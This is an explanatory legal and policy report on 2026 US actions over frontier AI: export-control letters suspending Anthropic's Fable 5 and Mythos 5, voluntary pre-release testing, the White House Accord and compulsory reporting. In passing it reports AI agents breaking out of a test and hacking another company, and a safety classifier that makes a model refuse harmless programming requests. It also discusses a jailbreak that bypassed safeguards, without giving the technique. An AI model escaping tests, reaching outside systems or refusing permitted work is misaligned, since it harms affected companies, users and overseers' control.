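Suppose a French engineer on a work visa joins Anthropic in San Francisco. She is a foreign person because she has neither American citizenship nor a green card. If the company lets her work directly with a model's weights, it has probably released technology to her, which the law treats as an export to France. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology there. Before 12 June it would not have needed one for these models, but from that evening Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination, including France.

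Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most users abroad but not foreigners in the United States, because an address shows roughly where a user is and not their citizenship. Business customers also pass on requests from staff and clients whom Anthropic knows nothing about. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a wrong guess risked prosecution. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers for a customer that sued over the order. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

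### Two accounts of the bypassed safeguard

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", he said, and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic later confirmed that the report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors and computing suppliers.

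Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. It doubted that any developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, and said that recalling models on this basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

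Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable models found all of them. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the severity of this jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for others to check, while officials have answered in general terms. But they had a legitimate worry that did not depend on those vulnerabilities. Fable is Mythos with added safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would have a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general sale. An official who hears of one jailbreak three days after launch cannot know whether a more serious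 one exists.

That is a good reason to investigate immediately, and perhaps to ask for a pause. Whether it also justified an order depends partly on what officials asked of Amodei and how long he had to respond, and both remain unclear. Sacks described a refusal, but Anthropic did not mention a request to withdraw the model in its statement that evening. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact on the day of the order, and that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

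### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other named or embargoed countries. That term is fairly narrow and covers work such as developing, operating or repairing military items on certain control lists, in support of an intelligence or reconnaissance unit of a country's armed forces.

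Russian military intelligence could plausibly want to use Fable, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing this. The law firm objects that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The government could reply that anyone can reach an online model from anywhere, so a Russian officer might borrow an account in France. This is a fair point, but he could also borrow one in the United States, and the letter did nothing to prevent that. Applicants also had little prospect of getting a licence, because BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial.

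The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. In some ways it fits better, because the text on FindLaw expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. Fable and Mythos had been on sale for three days, so the government would have to show that an earlier, broader identification covered them or that an interim control can come before identification. The word "interim" gives the second argument a little support, but the order of steps in the statute weakens it. The statute also requires the commerce secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely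 to use the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide rule. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June. Rep. Liccardo's office published it as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public process, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

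Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. He is probably right about the regulation, which gives the power to BIS alone, but his argument is weak under the statute, because Congress made an interagency process a condition of the power.

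Kessler also denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong and still worried about the underlying model, but the department has not published an assessment that would show whether it did.

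### Did Anthropic export anything?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. When a customer uses Fable, a request travels to a data centre and an answer comes back, but the model does not move. The legal analysis therefore depends on whether the government is trying to control the weights, the answers or the use of the model.

The weights are the easiest to bring under export law, since they are the technology itself. President Biden's administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and President Trump's administration abandoned that rule that May. The weights can still be controlled, because BIS's rules cover nearly all items in the United States, listed or not, and an "is informed" letter can apply to any of them. The exemption for published software fits a model whose weights anyone can download much better than one whose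 weights Anthropic keeps secret. A harder problem, raised by Mayer Brown, is that the rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item.

Even if the weights are controlled, this would have little effect on customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguard.

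The answers do reach the customer, and Rozenshtein's argument about them is the government's most promising one. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyberweapon, the explanation may be "technology", and sending it to a foreigner would be an export in the ordinary sense. But this would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and almost none of what people ask a chatbot calls for such answers. To support a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention outputs.

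The remaining issue is access, where the government's case is weakest. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's 2016 explanation that "potential access" is not enough because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, design or code.

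The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore transfer the technology gradually. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but this is laborious, and the deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway. The analogy is good, though distillation may be a more practical way to steal technology than reverse engineering. Even so, it would be odd to treat a student's few questions as a transfer of technology because someone else might ask millions.

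Members of Congress have acted as though the law does not cover access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Unpassed bills are weak evidence of what existing law covers, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, but this one is hard to explain if BIS already had the power.

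The government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department already bars some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on economic emergencies. But that law exempts "informational materials" from control, and it has no equivalent of the private export-control letter that takes effect immediately.

A court would therefore probably have upheld a control on the weights, might have upheld one on specified outputs, and should have rejected the ban on remote use. But judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit showed in September when it upheld one of the Pentagon's designations.

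### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It granted an exemption, though people called it a partial licence. The organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

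Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable in place, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. Mythos had a short list of known users, including operators of critical infrastructure, while anyone could subscribe to Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter he listed three commitments from Anthropic:

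- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In practice, this resembles a licence with conditions, although Anthropic officially no longer needs one.

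Anthropic also published more detailed promises of its own, including giving the government earlier access to important new models and providing computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and pass them to an older model.

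### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but a customer did. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation-technology company, had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right" to use Fable and argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 export-control statute. It also argued that Fable's answers were informational materials, for which section 4817 has the same exception as the sanctions law.

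The 2018 statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted unreasonably. Legion had a decent argument that a ban on remote use exceeded the department's powers. It would have had much more trouble attacking the evidence about the jailbreak.

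Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. This was sensible for Legion, since judges rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly to be litigated, and Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls might have helped Legion invoke it. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay for further litigation.

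The government can still use the same theory against the next model, and Kessler suggested that it might. At the July hearing he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order on testing models before release, though compliance is officially voluntary. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Speed, secrecy and the missing standard

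The letter's main advantage was speed. If Fable really had been providing cyberweapons, a procedure with a comment period would have been useless, and even an ordinary court case might have taken too long. Any workable power to stop a dangerous model must let officials act within hours.

The secrecy of the order is harder to defend. The government did not publish it, and outsiders first learned most of what they knew from Anthropic's statement. Bloomberg published the text four days later. Some details of a jailbreak should stay secret so that attackers can't use them, but that is no reason to withhold the legal grounds or the test that the department used. Without this information, other developers could not tell whether their own models might be treated the same way, and critics naturally wondered whether Lutnick was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth added to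 that suspicion by celebrating the order in public.

The department had a more open option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in the category its rules reserve for temporary controls on new items, which would apply the same threshold to every developer. Kessler was unenthusiastic about rules in general, and told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

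Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. A government should be wary of adopting a scale that the companies wrote, but in June the government had no published scale of its own.

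### The cost to users abroad

Lutnick made no general exception for allies, and no one consulted foreign customers or included them in the talks. Axios reported that losing access had set back allies' cyber capabilities. The exemption of 26 June helped American organisations first. After Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos to foreign partners, so it was apparently waiting for approval that it no longer legally needed.

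Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm. But companies that had built products on Fable had to rebuild them or wait, and their contracts often gave them little protection. Spencer Fane observes that the small credits suppliers give for outages are inadequate for one lasting 18 days, but that 18 days may be too short to justify ending a contract.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the episode proof that Washington holds a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A quicker option for foreign customers was to switch to Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese company that Lutnick's letter did not cover. Anthropic listed it among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

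## Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for the government to test AI companies' strongest models before release. No American statute requires these tests, but the leading companies take part. By December 2026 the process was based on that order, some testing agreements, a framework that the White House will not publish, and a short pledge signed by the leaders of six companies.

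### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a stricter version in May. The final order allows up to 30 days for the government's review, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains no command to any AI company. Trump addressed section 3, on new models, to officials at the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic spying agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). He gave them 60 days to build a test of how well AI models can hack and to design a framework for using it.

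Officials set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The testing process is classified. Secrecy makes sense for the test itself, because hostile governments could learn from a published list of tasks which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks. But a company that disputes the result cannot check how officials reached it, since they share assessments only "as appropriate". The order concerns only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help design a nerve agent.

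Suppose a company plans to give a new model to fifty banks and hospitals on 1 October and put it on general sale later. Under the framework, it can ask the government during development whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access from 1 September, with protections for its trade secrets, and work with them to choose the fifty early users, whom Trump called "trusted partners".

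The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that press reports had confused the two dates. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, define who can be a partner, or specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

Trump specified in section 3(c) that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore use export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, though he contradicted its spirit. Under section 5, the order also gives no one enforceable rights, so a company that wants a legal guarantee of confidentiality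 or of the 30-day limit needs a separate contract.

Trump had little choice about the disclaimer. He cited no statute that would support compulsory testing, and Just Security argued that courts would have stopped a compulsory scheme immediately. But a government would need a way to measure models before it could license them, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the order supplies one.

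### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Companies were giving models to the government before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions too. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that CAISI would assess the models' capabilities and security.

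CAISI can warn a company about a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard while there is still time to fix it, but it cannot block a release. The James Madison Institute saw this as an advantage. It argued that a few weeks of CAISI testing would give officials time to find threats and respond through existing channels, without a new law, and that whoever was in office would eventually use any compulsory checkpoint as a political weapon.

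In the June order, Trump gave CAISI's parent department only a consulting role and left decisions about hacking ability to the NSA's director. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. It is also one of the most secretive parts of government, so Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the job.

Testing with CAISI doesn't protect a company from action by other officials. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* noted that Anthropic had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the department imposed export controls on it.

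### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of organisations. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and that the release was limited "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

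The government's role in choosing the early users is unclear. OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government, while *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, said the government had vetted the participants. The criteria remain unpublished, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

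On 8 July, after holding up general access for twelve days, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch. The framework did not yet exist and was not due until the start of August, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else could look up how long the delay might last or what would end it.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The officials met their deadline, and on 4 August White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish it. Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the June order does not require publication, and that companies not invited to the meeting did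 not know what the framework contained.

The public details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly, and "national-security risks" is much broader than the hacking ability that the June order told the NSA to measure. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies review the model. Officials asked for models as close to their final form as possible.

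Employees would have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the limit would matter a great deal, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work and most oversight proposals ignore that stage. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents, some running on an unreleased model, had broken out of a test and hacked another company. A limit on internal use would address this risk, but only for the last month before release, and by then the company may have been using the model for some time.

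The framework's biggest weakness is that it leaves out open models. Officials can get a closed model withdrawn after release, as Lutnick showed in June, but they cannot recall an open one, so review before release is most valuable for open models. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer anyway, but American developers of open models might. Nolan found that some of these developers did not know whether they could submit a model, and worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

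Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it and three other agencies were withholding all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index of these records lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

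The government claimed three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal discussions. The last claim looks weak because the document is a finished policy that officials had already gone over with companies. Courts defer much more to the government on classified information, so it may well keep the document secret on that ground alone.

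*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, lists details that outsiders still could not find out in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The sharing question already matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a GPT-5.6 model in July. If the framework restricts such sharing, an ally could lose early access to American models without seeing the rule that caused it.

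### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had reached the systems of outside companies during testing. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

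Unlike the June order, which covers model testing, the accord covers how a company supervises itself. Each signatory promised four layers of control. The companies and the administration agreed dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December, according to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
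| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
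| External auditor | Let an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from the staff and auditors and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The external audit is the most valuable promise, because AI companies otherwise assess most of their own safety work, but it is easy to satisfy on paper. Kumari observed in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed when to hire the auditors but not when the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January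 before any outsider has completed an assessment.

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Public promises can still have some legal effect, but only after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a person suing over harm from a model could demand the auditor's reports as evidence.

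A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum calling the company a risk. He is to build a system through which companies warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its leaders nevertheless told companies in October that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They did not explain what they would do in such cases. At its first official meeting that week, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It adopted a charter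 giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

### Whether this is licensing

Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, argues there that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. He accepts that no single step created it, but he says officials now decide which models need review, influence who gets them early and tell companies when they may sell to the public, and have shown what can happen to a company that displeases them. Some conservatives and libertarians agree. On the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more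 arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy.

In the strict sense they are wrong, because OpenAI would have broken no known law by selling GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

Supporters of the process add that the companies consented. The America First Policy Institute describes the order as formalising an existing industry practice, since OpenAI already gave its models to trusted cyber-defenders before wider release. Just Security argued that by consenting, the leading companies also gain the appearance of government approval and a say in rules that smaller rivals will have to follow. OpenAI has said it will press for compulsory evaluations, because it doesn't think any single company should make such decisions alone.

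This is a good answer to the claim that the whole process is coerced, but it doesn't fit the case of GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI wanted to launch, said so publicly, and waited for officials to agree. A company can favour government testing in general and still give way on a particular launch only because a rival has just lost two products overnight.

The need for speed is a better defence of the improvised process. Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking ability in April, and Congress was not going to pass a testing law by June. Even Conner thinks the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The only alternative was no process at all, so improvising was reasonable for the first few months. This defence gets weaker with time, because the administration has had since August to publish its rules and ask Congress to authorise them.

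Reed, a writer at Semafor, partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the government was hiding very little because methods for evaluating these models barely exist yet. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to withhold seven pages. Officials can keep the hacking test classified and still publish the definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners, the time limits and the name of whoever makes the final decision. Conner says that if these stay unpublished, officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and turn down the other. He has no evidence that they have done anything like this, but outsiders cannot check.

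For the few companies with the strongest closed models, the process works like licensing at release. In some respects it is worse for them than formal licensing, which normally gives applicants published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal.

### What a company risks by refusing

No law punishes a company for staying out of the framework, but officials can use powers they hold for other purposes against it. They can send another export-control letter, as Lutnick and Kessler have both made clear. Agencies can also stop buying from the company, or exclude it under the supply-chain law that the D.C. Circuit read broadly in September. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

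A company also has to consider how officials might describe a refusal. The Atlantic Council quotes a White House official who told Politico that the June controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic has not accepted that account. But if officials see reluctance as a reason to compel a company, declining even an unreasonable request is risky.

Companies can also lose less time by cooperating. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new product, while most of Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days to products they were already using. A lawsuit would usually take longer than either. Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon's measures in 17 days, which is unusually quick, but the final judgment in the same court took more than five months. By then, newer models may have overtaken a frontier model. A company might therefore sensibly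 accept a month's delay even if it expected to win in court.

### Why a request is hard to challenge in court

Courts normally review an agency's action only when it is final and has legal consequences. A request to delay a launch has no legal consequences because the company can refuse. If the company agrees, the government can say that the company made the decision. Suing over the June order itself would not help, since it does not require companies to do anything and creates no enforceable rights.

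The Constitution offers a way round this where speech is involved. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission began telling book distributors by letter that it considered certain books unfit for young readers. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this was unlawful censorship, even though the commission itself could not punish anyone. In 2024 the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. A challenger must show that the official's conduct, taken in context, amounted to a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

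An AI company could argue that the June letter made a polite request threatening. It would then have to show that releasing a model is a form of speech, a question no Supreme Court decision has settled. If it is, a formal licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Officials who merely ask do not have to provide these safeguards, and the Rhode Island case was meant to prevent that kind of evasion.

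Other people have even less chance of winning in court. In a second case from 2024, social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts. The Court dismissed the suit because the users could not show that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was responsible. OpenAI's customers would have found this easier to show, since the company said openly that it had acted at the government's request. But they had no contract for a model that OpenAI had not yet sold them, and a judge could hardly have heard the case before the delay ended.

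## Compulsory reporting by AI developers

On 26 January 2024 the US Commerce Department sent a survey to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop the largest AI models, and the companies were legally required to answer. Officials meant the survey to begin a series of regular reports. President Trump cancelled the plan a year later, and the federal government has since relied mostly on voluntary testing that it arranges with a few companies. Several US states have passed their own reporting laws.

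### The power to demand information

The survey rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Title I of the Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand information and reports from "any person", make them keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. It applies even to companies without a defence contract. A 2012 executive order passed the power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to BIS, its export-control bureau.

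The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which gives officials wide discretion.

Congress also required that an official with the proper authority define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that the government make sure no responsible agency already has adequate data. The second requirement matters more now than in 2024, because CAISI has since examined many unreleased models. A company could argue that the Commerce Department already has adequate data, which might work for a model CAISI has tested but not for one still in planning.

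If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and to punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as refusing a Title I order. Courts usually enforce an agency's questions if they are relevant, reasonably specific and within its authority, so a company would have trouble resisting a written demand. It would have a better chance of keeping inspectors out because, although Section 705 does not mention warrants, the company could probably insist on one under the Supreme Court's 1978 *Barlow's* decision.

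### What the 2024 rule would have required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The first step was a survey in 2024, and in September that year the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

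The rule would have required companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computational operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). They would also have had to report any computing cluster, a set of machines joined by fast networking, that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The rule covered American citizens and companies and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign developer training abroad would not have had to report.

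Reports were due every quarter and covered that quarter and the company's plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done about them;
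- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model could help non-state groups make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events by deception, or copy itself.

BIS justified all this as a study of industry. It argued that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, radar and security software, so the government had to know who was building the best models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This argument fits section 705 well. BIS had a harder time justifying questions about biological weapons, because a chatbot's ability to help a terrorist has little to do with what American factories can produce. It argued that the answers would show whether the defence industry needed new investment to counter such threats. A court might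 have accepted this, since the Act lets the president decide what information is needed, but no one tested the argument.

### A training run just above the line

Suppose a company in Texas plans to train a model on 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they could in theory perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the cluster threshold, so the company would not have to report the cluster.

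Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, this estimate uses 40% of their maximum speed, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate the run passes 10²⁶ operations on its 58th day. The company would have to report a 64-day run, which would use about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but not a 55-day run on the same machines, which would use about 0.95 × 10²⁶.

If the rule had been in force and the 64-day run had been due to start on 1 September 2025, the run would have fallen within the six months after the end of March, so the company would have had to include it in its first-quarter report, due on 15 April. Allowing for BIS's questions and the 30 days to answer them, officials could have known about the model and its security by early June, almost three months before training began. Later reports would have covered the finished model and its test results. If the company then did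 nothing else above the reporting threshold, it would still have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

Under the voluntary framework of 2026, by contrast, officials may first see a model 30 days before trusted partners get it. But they can test the model itself, while the 2024 rule would have given them only the company's description of it.

### What remains of the federal power

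Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never made the rule final. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left the statute and the 2012 delegation unchanged. BIS could send AI companies another compulsory survey without new legislation, and it still surveys other industries. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing. Newsroom America categorises the announcement under the Act.

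A more immediate problem is that the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026 and then, in a funding law that Trump signed on 2 September, to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The Act, including section 705, was therefore in force on 5 December 2026, with six days left. Negotiators were discussing another temporary funding law that would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That law would be a natural place to extend the Act again, but the negotiators had not reached a deal.

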